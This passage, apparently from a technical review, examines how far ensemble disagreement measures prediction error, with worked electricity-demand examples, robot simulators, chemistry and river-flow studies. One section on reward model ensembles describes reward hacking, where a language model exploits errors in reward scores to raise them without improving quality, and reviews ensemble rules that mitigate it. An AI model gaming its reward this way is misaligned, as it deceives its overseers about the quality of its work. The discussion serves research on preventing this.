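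*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, had reported similar results for image classifiers in 2022. It compared an ensemble of four networks with a single, much wider network of about the same accuracy, and calculated how much each improved on one small network for each image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and about 0.77 on a newly collected set. For another type of small network, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.61. For the error measure used, the ensemble's improvement on its average member equals the variance among the members, so disagreement tended to be higher on the images where a bigger network would also have done better.

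Abe and colleagues also found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were less certain on those images too. When they compared images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost identical on familiar and unfamiliar sets. This weakens the case for ensembles of classifiers, because one network's probabilities already provide most of the warning. The finding matters less for ordinary regression models, which have no such probabilities. Abe and colleagues studied only neural networks, and they say the results do not necessarily apply to random forests or boosted trees.

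### Why larger models disagree less

If each of ten forecasters is the mean of 64 independently trained networks, the standard deviation among the ten is about an eighth of that among single networks, because the variance of a mean falls in proportion to the number of terms. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, tested this by training small networks on four noisy points from a sine curve and averaging them in groups. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, the disagreement between group means shrank towards zero across the whole range, including far from any data point, even though the data, and therefore the real uncertainty, had not changed.

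Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many units, so several wide networks behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch trained networks of increasing width to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed about the same, while disagreement fell both on digits and on pictures of clothes and house numbers that the networks had never seen. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different parts of it, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. However, the extraction procedure rewarded the smaller networks for being different, so the result shows that a wide network contains diverse parts but not that averaging over them caused the agreement. Kirsch presents the idea as consistent with the evidence but unproved.

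The training procedure can also determine how much large models disagree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows this for linear models with more weights than data points. Suppose a demand model has an input that is 1 on a new public holiday and 0 on every day in the record. Gradient descent leaves that input's weight at its random starting value, because the training data give no reason to change it. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1 GWh, the members' spread on the holiday is about 0.1 GWh. If the developer chooses 10 GWh instead, the spread is about 10 GWh, even though the data are the same. If training also penalises large weights, every member ends with a weight of zero for that input, and the members all agree. In each case, the spread does not depend on the holiday's actual effect, which might be a fall of 20 GWh.

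Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, agree that disagreement shrinks as models grow but dispute that this makes ensembles less useful. They split the reducible part of a language model's loss (its prediction error on text) into two parts. The visible part is the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, and corresponds to ambiguity in regression. The invisible part is the error that remains in the ensemble because all members share it. Across several families of models, the visible part fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33.

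In the family that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, these exponents mean that a tenfold increase in size reduces the part of the error visible as disagreement by about 17 per cent and the invisible part by about 32 per cent. Disagreement therefore shrinks in absolute terms but covers a growing share of the error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also predict that ensembles will eventually beat single models with the same total number of parameters, contrary to what Abe and colleagues concluded. Most of the ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap narrowed with size. These results are for models that predict the next piece of text, and nobody has shown that the same exponents hold for regression.

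Training the members to disagree does not solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement during training, and disagreement rose at every model size. But the members also became less accurate, which largely cancelled the gain for the ensemble.

### Members that share parts

Training several complete models takes a lot of compute, so developers often let the members share some of it. BatchEnsemble, for example, keeps one shared weight matrix and gives each member only a small adjustment to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. According to *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), its members hardly disagree, and its accuracy and calibration closely match those of a single network.

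Members can also share the early part of training and separate later. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share of disagreement lost in this way is about

$$0.857\,\Bigl(\frac{b}{T}\Bigr)^{0.445},$$

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members have in common. Separating halfway costs 63 per cent of the disagreement between fully independent models, and even sharing only the first hundredth costs about 11 per cent. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when, after separating, the members trained only small add-on matrices, a popular technique known as LoRA. By contrast, independent members that differed in both starting weights and data order disagreed only about 4 per cent more than members that differed in starting weights alone.

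#### A robot's simulator

The drawback of sharing is clearest in a study of a walking robot. Engineers sometimes train a robot's controller inside a learned simulator, or world model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The controller can exploit the simulator's mistakes, so one published method uses five ensemble members and subtracts their spread from the controller's reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the released version of that method.

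The simulator's five members share one trunk, the main part of the network, and differ only in small output layers, so 89 per cent of each member's parameters are identical to those of the other four. The simulator runs for many steps, and after each one the released code gives every member the ensemble mean as its next input. After 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent of the true values lay within one spread of the prediction, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated normal distribution.

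Suppose the five members' predictions of the robot's position drift from the true position by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 millimetres per step. After 100 steps the ensemble mean is wrong by 500 millimetres. If every member restarts from the mean at each step, the standard deviation of their predictions is still only 1.6 millimetres at the end. If each member continues from its own previous prediction, the differences accumulate and the standard deviation reaches 158 millimetres. That is a much better warning, but it is still far smaller than the error because all five members drift in the same direction.

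Singh saw a similar pattern in the real system. When each member ran on its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The spread was already too small after a single step, when no error had accumulated. Singh also trained five complete networks separately. When each ran on its own predictions, coverage was 60 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for members that shared a trunk. This comparison used only four test sequences, and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

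The study covers one robot, one gait and one dataset with 200 seconds of movement. Nobody recorded whether the released model had trained on the same data. Singh did not train a controller, so the practical harm from the undersized spread is unknown.

### Reward models and scores without a zero

Language-model developers face the same difficulties with reward models, which score the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the scores, raising its scores without improving quality. This is known as reward hacking or over-optimisation.

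Reward model scores have no natural zero, because a choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. The coefficient of variation is therefore as arbitrary for them as it is for Celsius temperatures. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 1, 3 and 5 and another 2, 4 and 6. Each model scores the second response one point higher, and the standard deviation is 2 for both, but the coefficient of variation is 67 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second.

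Afrin and Shihab therefore put the scores on a common scale first. They subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide by another, fitting both constants on separate data. If the constants to subtract here are 1, 3 and 5, and no rescaling is needed, the first response scores 0 from all three models and the second scores 1, so the models differed only in their offsets. As with standardised targets, the spread of the adjusted scores is a better measure of disagreement than their coefficient of variation.

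*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Each almost always worked better than a single reward model. When 25 per cent of the training labels were corrupted, picking the highest-scoring of many responses still led to over-optimisation with the mean, but not with the two more cautious rules. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty to prevent this, which keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

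Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for the effective score,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the reward models' scores r, and β sets how cautious the rule is. For scores of 1, 2 and 6 the result is 2.78 if β is 10 and 1.78 if β is 1. It approaches the mean of 3 as β grows and the lowest score of 1 as β shrinks. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the rule with a penalty for disagreement.

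None of these rules helps when all the reward models overrate the same response, because even the lowest score is then too high. Afrin and Shihab report that Eisenstein and colleagues found such failures in ensembles in 2023 experiments. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, protected against these failures better than ensembles whose members differed only in the later training on people's choices. But their members still shared errors that the language model could exploit. This fits the finding that language models disagree much less when they share much of their training.

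Giving one shared network several output layers takes less compute than using separate networks. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a language model trained with three such outputs reached about the same final quality as one trained with three complete reward models. This does not contradict the robot study, because the experiment did not measure whether the spread matched the errors.

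Searching for high scores makes shared errors more harmful. Suppose a system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest ensemble mean. The winner is likely to be a response that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if the errors of the ensemble mean average zero and have no heavier tails than a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's expected overrating is at most

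$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this limit is 1.2 points for 16 responses and 1.7 for 256. Adding members reduces v only to the extent that their errors are independent. The same applies to an engineer who searches a regression ensemble for the design with the best predicted performance, because the search favours designs whose performance the ensemble overestimates.

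The members' scores cannot reveal how large the shared error is, so measuring it requires an outside reference, such as human experts or a test with a known answer. If the reference has random errors of its own, they enter the comparison with every member equally and look exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference can remove this effect. Let e be the error of the ensemble mean, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of two references. The measured errors are then e − η₁ and e − η₂, and if the three are independent,

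$$\operatorname{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\;e-\eta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(e).$$

A grid operator could do the same for demand with two separate metering systems. The method fails if the references make the same mistakes, as two closely related language models might.

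## Ranking predictions by their likely error

Ensemble disagreement can often rank predictions at least roughly by error, so that inputs with more disagreement tend to have larger errors. This ranking is useful even though disagreement can't guarantee that any single prediction is accurate.

### Two tests of a ranking

Suppose an ensemble forecasts one day's electricity demand for six towns, and meters later record the true demand. The relative error in the table is the absolute error as a percentage of the ensemble mean:

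| Town | Ensemble mean (GWh) | Spread (GWh) | Coefficient of variation | True demand (GWh) | Absolute error (GWh) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 15% | 12 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.0 | 10% | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| 3 | 50 | 2.5 | 5% | 51 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 80 | 4.8 | 6% | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 100 | 4.0 | 4% | 110 | 10 | 10% |
| 6 | 200 | 6.0 | 3% | 192 | 8 | 4% |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the spreads with the order of the absolute errors. From smallest to largest, the spreads of towns 1 to 6 have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6, and their errors have ranks 2, 3, 1, 4, 6 and 5. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of town i, and n is the number of towns, the formula is

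$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. In 11 of the 15 pairs of towns, the town with the larger spread also has the larger error. Only the order counts, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes, so the variance gives the same result as the standard deviation.

The rank correlation treats a mix-up between two tiny errors like one between two huge errors. Sparsification gives more weight to the huge ones. It removes the prediction with the largest spread, calculates the root-mean-square error of the rest, and repeats. The resulting curve is compared with that of a perfect ordering, which removes the largest actual errors first:

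| Towns kept | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (GWh), largest spread removed first | 5.69 | 5.10 | 5.34 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 2.00 |
| Error (GWh), largest error removed first | 5.69 | 4.34 | 2.74 | 2.16 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

The area between the two curves summarises the ranking in one number. Here the average gap is 0.89 GWh, or 0.16 when divided by the error for all six towns. A perfect ordering scores 0, and removing towns at random would score about 0.49. Nearly half of the area comes from the step with four towns left, because removing towns by spread has taken out town 4 and kept town 5, which has the largest error.

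No realistic spread could match the perfect ordering, because that ordering uses the true values. Suppose that errors are normally distributed around zero and that each spread is exactly the standard deviation of the error. If one prediction has r times the spread of another, the probability that it also has the larger error is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r.$$

If errors are normally distributed with the predicted spread, an input with twice the spread of another has the larger error 70 per cent of the time, and one with three times the spread has it 80 per cent of the time. If all inputs are equally uncertain, the figure is 50 per cent and they cannot be ranked. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) simulates this case with sets of five draws from one normal distribution. The spreads were the right size on average, but they differed only by chance and had no relation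 to the errors. A good ensemble can therefore show a weak rank correlation between spread and error when the inputs hardly differ in difficulty.

### Withholding predictions

A system can use the ranking to filter predictions by setting a limit on disagreement. It gives the user predictions whose spread is at or below the limit and sends the other cases to a person, a slower simulation or a laboratory. A lower limit keeps fewer predictions, but they are usually more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (2026) describes this trade-off with a risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the fraction of predictions kept and risk is their average error.

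With a limit of 3 GWh, the rule keeps towns 1 to 3, and the root-mean-square error falls 62 per cent, from 5.69 to 2.16 GWh. Tightening the limit does not always reduce the error. A limit of 5 GWh withholds only town 6 and leaves an error of 5.10 GWh. A limit of 4.5 GWh also withholds town 4, whose forecast was fairly good, and the error rises to 5.34 GWh.

The best limit depends on how much it costs to replace a withheld prediction. Suppose each forecast costs the supplier the square of its error, and preparing a forecast by hand costs 50 on the same scale. Using all six forecasts costs 194. Withholding town 6 lowers the total to 180, and withholding the three towns with the largest spreads lowers it to 164, the lowest total possible with this ranking. If a manual forecast costs 70 instead, the supplier does best to use all six. A developer would choose the limit using past predictions and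 check it on others, because a limit that works for six towns on one day may do so only by chance.

Finding the few worst predictions can matter more than ordering all of them. *Outlier-detection for reactive machine learned potential energy surfaces* compares ways to find them for models that predict the energy of molecules as they react. Ensembles were highly reliable at detecting the structures with large errors, and an ensemble of six networks did only slightly better than one of three. A Gaussian mixture model, which doesn't require several complete networks, was about as good as the ensemble of six. Another single-network method became much less reliable when it could flag 400 structures or fewer.

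The same ranking can guide new measurements. Harispe and colleagues found that 9,748 of their artificial droplet inputs, less than 1 per cent, had a coefficient of variation above 20 per cent. Most of these inputs lay near the boundaries between flow regimes. They drew about 210 of them as starting points for new simulations, giving those with higher coefficients a greater chance of selection.

### How well ensembles have ranked errors

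In one of the broadest tests, *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions* (Bosnić and Kononenko, 2010) compared nine ways to estimate the reliability of single predictions. One was the variance among the predictions of 50 bagged models, which are models trained on different bootstrap samples. Others measured how well the model predicted similar examples, or how much a prediction changed when the training data was modified. The comparison covered 28 data sets and eight types of model, for a total of 224 experiments, and each example was predicted by a model that had not trained on it. An experiment counted as a success if the estimate had a statistically significant positive correlation with the error.

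The bagged variance ranked second on average. The best estimate added this variance to the difference between a prediction and the average target of the nearest training examples, and it succeeded in 54 per cent of the experiments. Results varied widely between data sets, with 81 per cent of all combinations of estimate and model succeeding in one and 1 per cent in another, which had 20 examples. Size did not fully explain this variation, since a data set with 286 examples reached 6 per cent.

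Bosnić and Kononenko also tested all nine estimates on part of the examples and used whichever did best there. This succeeded in 73 per cent of experiments, but they could run it on only 15 of the data sets, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with 54 per cent.

A reliability estimate can have a statistically significant correlation with the error and still be of little use. In one medical example, a model predicted when the disease would return for 1,035 breast cancer patients. The best reliability estimate had a correlation of only 0.071 with the error, which was significant because there were so many patients. A correlation that small explains about half a per cent of the variation in the errors and would hardly help a doctor decide which predictions to trust.

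#### Recent tests in chemistry

Ribes, Dunlop and Mercado (2026), in *TACK*, studied PROTACs, molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. They predicted each molecule's potency, on a logarithmic scale of concentration, and the largest percentage of the protein it removes. For each quantity they trained 500 models, which differed in input features, training data and type (neural networks or boosted trees). They kept about a tenth of the data for testing, choosing the molecules least similar to the rest so that the test would resemble work on new compounds.

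They then compared three ensembles. One averaged all 500 models and one averaged the 25 versions of the best type. For the third, a selection procedure repeatedly added the model that most reduced the error on a fifth of the test data, and the other four fifths served for the comparison:

| Ensemble | Potency: error | Potency: rank correlation | Maximum degradation: error | Maximum degradation: rank correlation |
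|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 models | 0.683 | 0.355 | 22.9 | 0.694 |
| 25 versions of the best type | 0.685 | 0.303 | 22.4 | 0.614 |
| Selected ensemble | 0.672 | 0.207 | 21.3 | 0.543 |

The selected ensemble was the most accurate of the three for both quantities, but its disagreement was the least useful for ranking its errors. Choosing members only for accuracy can therefore make their disagreement a less reliable sign of error. The weaker models in the full set may improve the ranking because they make different errors on unfamiliar molecules, but the experiment didn't test this.

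If spreads and errors are related in the way two correlated normal variables are, a rank correlation of 0.355 means that the prediction with the larger spread has the larger error in about 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Correlations of 0.207 and 0.694 correspond to about 57 and 75 per cent. Ribes and colleagues call the correlations modest and suspect noise from differences between laboratories, which the spread does not reflect.

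Other tests give similar figures. *RetroTAC* (2026), which predicts how hard PROTACs are to make, reports rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.37 between ensemble spread and error on 1,854 molecules. *Enhancing Transthyretin Binding Affinity Prediction with a Consensus Model* finds that error rises with spread overall, but the correlation for individual compounds was only 0.28. That is a Pearson correlation, which a few extreme cases can distort, and one mercury salt had an error of 84.7, far larger than most.

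*POINT²* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on ten properties of polymers, such as density, melting temperature and permeability to gases. Random forests that estimate the whole range of likely values had average rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.42. Neural networks that made repeated predictions with random units switched off, which approximates an ensemble with less computation, were more accurate for almost every property but reached only 0.08 to 0.27. The forests may have ranked predictions better because a range of likely values includes noise as well as disagreement.

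Good results on other measures of uncertainty don't show that an ensemble ranks predictions well by their likely error. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) compared methods on 22 data sets of drug properties and found that ensembles gave consistently strong results. But it evaluated the intervals around predictions, and it warns that anyone who mainly wants to rank candidates would also need to assess the ranking.

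### The predicted value as a baseline

Errors often grow with the quantity being predicted. A forecast of electricity demand usually has a larger error in gigawatt-hours for a city than for a village, and the ensemble members' forecasts are usually further apart for the city too. The spread can then rank errors well merely because it is large where the prediction is large, and a user could get the same ranking by sorting a single model's predictions by size.

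For example, ranking the six towns by the ensemble mean works better than ranking them by the spread, with a rank correlation with the error of 0.77 rather than 0.66 and an area of 0.08 rather than 0.16. In real data, Gallant and Wilson (2026) found in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* that ranking river-flow forecasts by predicted flow worked nearly as well as ranking them by spread.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be even when the spread is perfect. Suppose the spread s is the coefficient k times the demand m, and each error e is a normal draw with standard deviation s. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

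$$\ln s=\ln k+\ln m,\qquad \ln|e|=\ln k+\ln m+\ln|z|,$$

where z is a standard normal variable. The variance of ln|z| is π²/8, or 1.23. If k and m are independent and their logarithms have variances v_k and v_m, the correlation between ln s and ln|e| is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_k+v_m}{v_k+v_m+\pi^2/8}}.$$

Suppose that in two thirds of the towns the demand m is within a factor of 2.7 of its typical value (a standard deviation of 1 for ln m), and the coefficient of variation k is within a factor of 1.35 of its own (a standard deviation of 0.3 for ln k). The spread then has a correlation of 0.69 with the error, but the demand alone has a correlation of 0.66. Nearly all of the spread's correlation with the error therefore comes from the size of the demand, so it is weak evidence that disagreement is informative.

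Any test of ranking should therefore compare the spread with the predicted value, as well as with random and perfect orderings. Ribes and colleagues do not report this comparison, which makes the result for maximum degradation in the TACK study hard to interpret. Most measured values there lie near the upper limit of 100 per cent. Where all the models predict almost complete degradation, their spread must be small, and their errors are usually small too, because most such molecules do work well. The predicted percentage might thus rank errors nearly as well as the spread.

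Elapsed time can also be a simple alternative to ensemble disagreement for flagging likely errors. Wai, Boyer and Kolemen (2022), in *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, trained five networks to reconstruct the position and shape of the plasma in a tokamak, each on a different random 90 per cent of the training discharges. Disagreement grew towards the end of a discharge, when errors were also larger, and the researchers suggest relying on the networks only while disagreement stays below a threshold. However, every error of 3 centimetres or more fell within the first or last 200 milliseconds, so elapsed time alone could flag the early ones. Disagreement could be more useful for flagging the late ones, because many discharges stop unexpectedly.

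### Spread or coefficient of variation

When the spread is proportional to the size of the prediction, dividing by the ensemble mean cancels the size. In the model above, the division turns ln s into ln k, so the coefficient ranks predictions by how unusual their disagreement is for their size. Whether this improves the ranking depends on which errors the user wants to find. For the six towns, the results are:

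| Towns ranked by | Rank correlation with absolute error | Rank correlation with relative error | Area between curves (absolute error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.08 |
| Coefficient of variation | −0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

A supplier who pays for every missing gigawatt-hour and withholds the forecasts with the highest coefficients of variation would first discard those for towns 1 and 2, whose errors are only 2 and 3 GWh. This would raise the root-mean-square error of the remaining forecasts from 5.69 to 6.73 GWh. But the engineer who adds a percentage margin would be right to distrust the forecasts for those two towns first.

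The six towns are an extreme case. In the logarithmic model, the coefficient correlates weakly with the absolute error (0.20) and slightly more with the relative error (0.26). Demand alone has no correlation with the relative error. The coefficient's correlation of 0.26 may therefore be more informative about the ensemble than a spread's correlation of 0.69, because none of the coefficient's correlation comes from the size of the demand.

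Using a small ensemble weakens the coefficient's ranking more than the spread's. With five members, the chance variation in the estimated spread is larger than the real variation in k assumed here. The coefficient's correlation with the relative error falls from 0.26 to about 0.16, while the spread's correlation with the absolute error falls from 0.69 to about 0.64. Ranking relative errors therefore needs more members than ranking absolute errors.

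Some studies avoid the choice by predicting logarithms, which makes both the errors and the spread relative. The TACK study does this for potency, and Xu and colleagues do it for gas permeabilities. Using logarithms may be one reason potency has a lower rank correlation than maximum degradation, although the models predicted potency much better.

Harispe and colleagues chose the coefficient because predicted droplet sizes vary widely, and this fits their use of percentage error to judge their networks. Zuin and Veloso compared the coefficient with their ensemble's performance on electricity demand. Neither study also ranked its predictions by the spread. A direct comparison would rank the same predictions by the spread, the coefficient and the predicted value, and score each ranking against both absolute and relative errors. No such comparison appears to have been published, though it would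 need only the members' predictions and the true values.

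## Whether the spread is as large as the errors

A grid operator deciding how much reserve to hold needs a spread that matches the size of the errors as well as ranking the predictions by reliability. Developers can compare the spread with the errors on past predictions, and the errors are often at least twice as large.

### Coverage and the ratio of error to spread

The six towns whose errors served to test a ranking can also serve to test the size of the spread:

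| Town | Spread (GWh) | Absolute error (GWh) | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8 | 1.3 |

For N past predictions with intervals from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, coverage (the share of true values inside their intervals) is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i: L_i\le y_i\le U_i\,\}.$$

If errors are normally distributed and the spread is the right size, an interval of one spread on either side of the ensemble mean should contain about 68 per cent of the true values. Here it contains two of the six. An interval of 1.65 spreads on either side should contain about 90 per cent, and it contains five of the six. The same ensemble can therefore look poor at one width and acceptable at another.

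The ratio of error to spread can be computed without an interval. The root-mean-square error of the six forecasts is 5.69 GWh and the root-mean-square spread is 3.82 GWh, so the ratio is 1.49. Gallant and Wilson point out that one must average the squared spreads before taking the root. Averaging the spreads themselves gives 3.47 GWh and raises the ratio to 1.64, which makes the ensemble look worse than it is. Weather forecasters usually report the inverse, spread divided by error, which is 0.67 for the towns.

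### What the ratio should be

A ratio of exactly 1 is not quite the right target for a small ensemble. Suppose that the members are interchangeable, meaning that their predictions for one input are independent draws from the same distribution, with centre c and variance v. Suppose also that the true value behaves like one more draw from that distribution. Then

$$f_m=c+d_m,\qquad y=c+d_0,$$

where d₀, d₁, …, d_M are independent and all have variance v. The error of the ensemble mean is

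$$y-\bar f=d_0-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_m .$$

The variances of independent terms add up. The first term contributes v, because the truth lies some distance from the centre. The second contributes v/M, because the mean of a few members also misses the centre. The expected squared error is therefore

$$v+\frac vM=v\,\frac{M+1}{M}.$$

The squared spread, with the divisor M − 1, equals v on average, so the typical error should be the spread times √((M + 1)/M). The factor √((M + 1)/M) is 1.10 for five members, 1.05 for ten and 1.005 for a hundred. Gallant and Wilson multiply the spread by this factor before comparing it with the errors. If the town forecasts came from five members, the corrected ratio would be 1.36 instead of 1.49.

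By the same reasoning, the truth is equally likely to hold any of the six ranks when it is ranked with the five members, so it falls outside their range on one day in three, even if the ensemble is perfect in this sense. The common interval of 1.65 spreads on either side of the mean is also too narrow for five members. With normally distributed predictions, it covers about 79 per cent of true values instead of 90, partly because of the missing factor and partly because five members give only a rough estimate of the spread. Reaching 90 per cent takes about 2.3 spreads, which on day A widens the interval from 97.4–102.6 GWh to 96.3–103.7 GWh.

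#### The two assumptions

The target of 1 for the corrected ratio rests on two assumptions: that the members share no error, and that the spread represents all the random variation in the outcome. If the members share an error B on some input, and the outcome has noise with standard deviation n that the members do not model, the square of the corrected ratio is

$$\frac{B^2+n^2+v/M}{v\,(M+1)/M}.$$

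On day A of the demand example, v is 2.5. If demand fluctuates by 5 GWh for reasons outside the inputs and there is no shared error, the ratio is 2.9, although nothing is wrong with the five models. With neither noise nor shared error, the ratio would be only 0.41, because the mean of five models is closer to the truth than a typical member. Choosing 1 as the target ratio is therefore a convention about what the spread should represent, and a ratio of 3 could come from noise, shared error or both.

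#### When a ratio of 1 is misleading

Weather services rely heavily on the same comparison. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give three conditions for the truth to be interchangeable with the members over many forecasts. The truth must have the same long-run average and variance as a member, and it must correlate with a member as strongly as two members correlate with each other. If all three conditions hold, the corrected ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that they hold, because errors in the three quantities can cancel.

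One of their simulations shows how the spread can match the error on average while the forecasts are biased on particular days. In a version for electricity, suppose that demand averages 100 GWh with a standard deviation of 10, and that each member's forecasts have the same average but a standard deviation of 20, so the members exaggerate the swings in demand. Let the covariance be 330 between two members and 180 between a member and the truth. The expected squared spread is 400 − 330, or 70. For a large ensemble, the expected squared error of the mean is 100 + 330 − 2 × 180, which is also 70, so the ratio of spread to error is 1. But on a day when the ensemble mean is 130 GWh, actual demand will be about 116 and will fall among the lowest members almost every time.

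Dirkson and Buehner found that the usual rank check also fails to detect this fault. Forecasters count how often the true value falls at each rank among the members' forecasts, and equal counts are supposed to indicate a sound ensemble. The counts were equal in the simulation because the misses on days with high forecasts balanced those on other days. Tuning an ensemble until its ratio of spread to error is 1 can therefore make its forecasts worse.

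The relation also describes an average over many forecasts and may not hold for a single one. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, expected the spread to be most useful for predicting the error when the spread is much larger or smaller than usual.

Some ensembles have a spread about as large as their errors. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes a neural network that imitates the atmosphere and was trained on a score for whole ensembles. In its nine-member weather forecasts, the ratio of spread to error was within 4 per cent of 1 for every quantity from the third day onwards. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) presents a short-term rain forecasting ensemble whose spread, with 16 members, was only about 0.43 times its error. Its developers say such under-dispersion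 is common in radar-based rain forecasts, where sharp individual forecasts have priority.

### A test on river flow

Most users of regression models build ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds and learn to minimise squared error, and nothing in this training adjusts the spread to the errors. Gallant and Wilson tested such an ensemble on 269 rivers without dams or other regulation in western Canada. Their model, an LSTM (a type of neural network for sequences), predicts a river's flow on one day from rainfall and temperature over the previous year and from fixed features of the catchment, the area that drains into the river. They trained ten copies on the years 1980 to 2005, used 2006 to 2012 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2013 to 2022, which gave 877,729 combinations of catchment and day.

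The individual predictions were good by the standards of the field. The median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average flow, was 0.75. Gallant and Wilson then sorted each catchment's days into ten equal groups by flow. For each group they divided the standard deviation of the errors by the corrected spread, after subtracting the group's average error so that a constant bias would not count:

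| Group of days | Ratio, grouped by observed flow | Ratio, grouped by predicted flow |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Fifth tenth | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Ninth tenth | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Highest tenth | 5.8 | 4.3 |

At ordinary observed flows, errors were about twice the corrected spread. The gap widened quickly for floods. The next table shows days on which the observed flow exceeded a level from the catchment's own record for 1980 to 2005:

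| Observed flow above the record's | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ÷ corrected spread | 5.7 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| Number of catchment-days | 100,974 | 13,295 | 2,023 | 603 |

Flows above the 99.9th percentile were 2.3 times as frequent in the test years as expected from the earlier record, so the days with the worst ratios are also becoming more common. The ratio exceeded 1 in all 269 catchments, although it was only 1.03 in the best one.

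Over the same days, the spread ranked the errors very well. The area between its sparsification curve and the perfect one was 0.071. When Gallant and Wilson discarded the tenth of days with the largest spread, the root-mean-square error of the rest fell to 29 per cent of its original value, compared with 14 per cent for a perfect ordering. Discarding the tenth with the highest predicted flow reduced the error to 35 per cent, so one model's predictions are enough to achieve most of the reduction. Ranking the errors well did not mean that the spread matched their size. In the tenth of catchments where the spread ranked errors best, the median ratio was 3.5, compared with 2.0 to 3.1 in the other groups.

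#### How far to trust the largest figures

Gallant and Wilson caution against reading the ratios as pure model error, because the recorded flows are also uncertain. Gauging stations measure the water level and convert it to a flow with a fitted curve. Recorded high flows are generally uncertain by 10 to 20 per cent, and by more when a flood's level lies beyond those used to fit the curve. Gallant and Wilson argue that this uncertainty cannot explain the rapid growth of the ratio, and they put more weight on the growth than on the ratio's absolute level. Dirkson and Buehner's method would first subtract the variance of the measurement error from the squared error. For example, if errors of 5 millimetres a day included a gauge error of 3, the remainder would be √(25 − 9), or 4. The river study did not subtract this variance, so its ratios are upper limits on the part that better models could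 remove.

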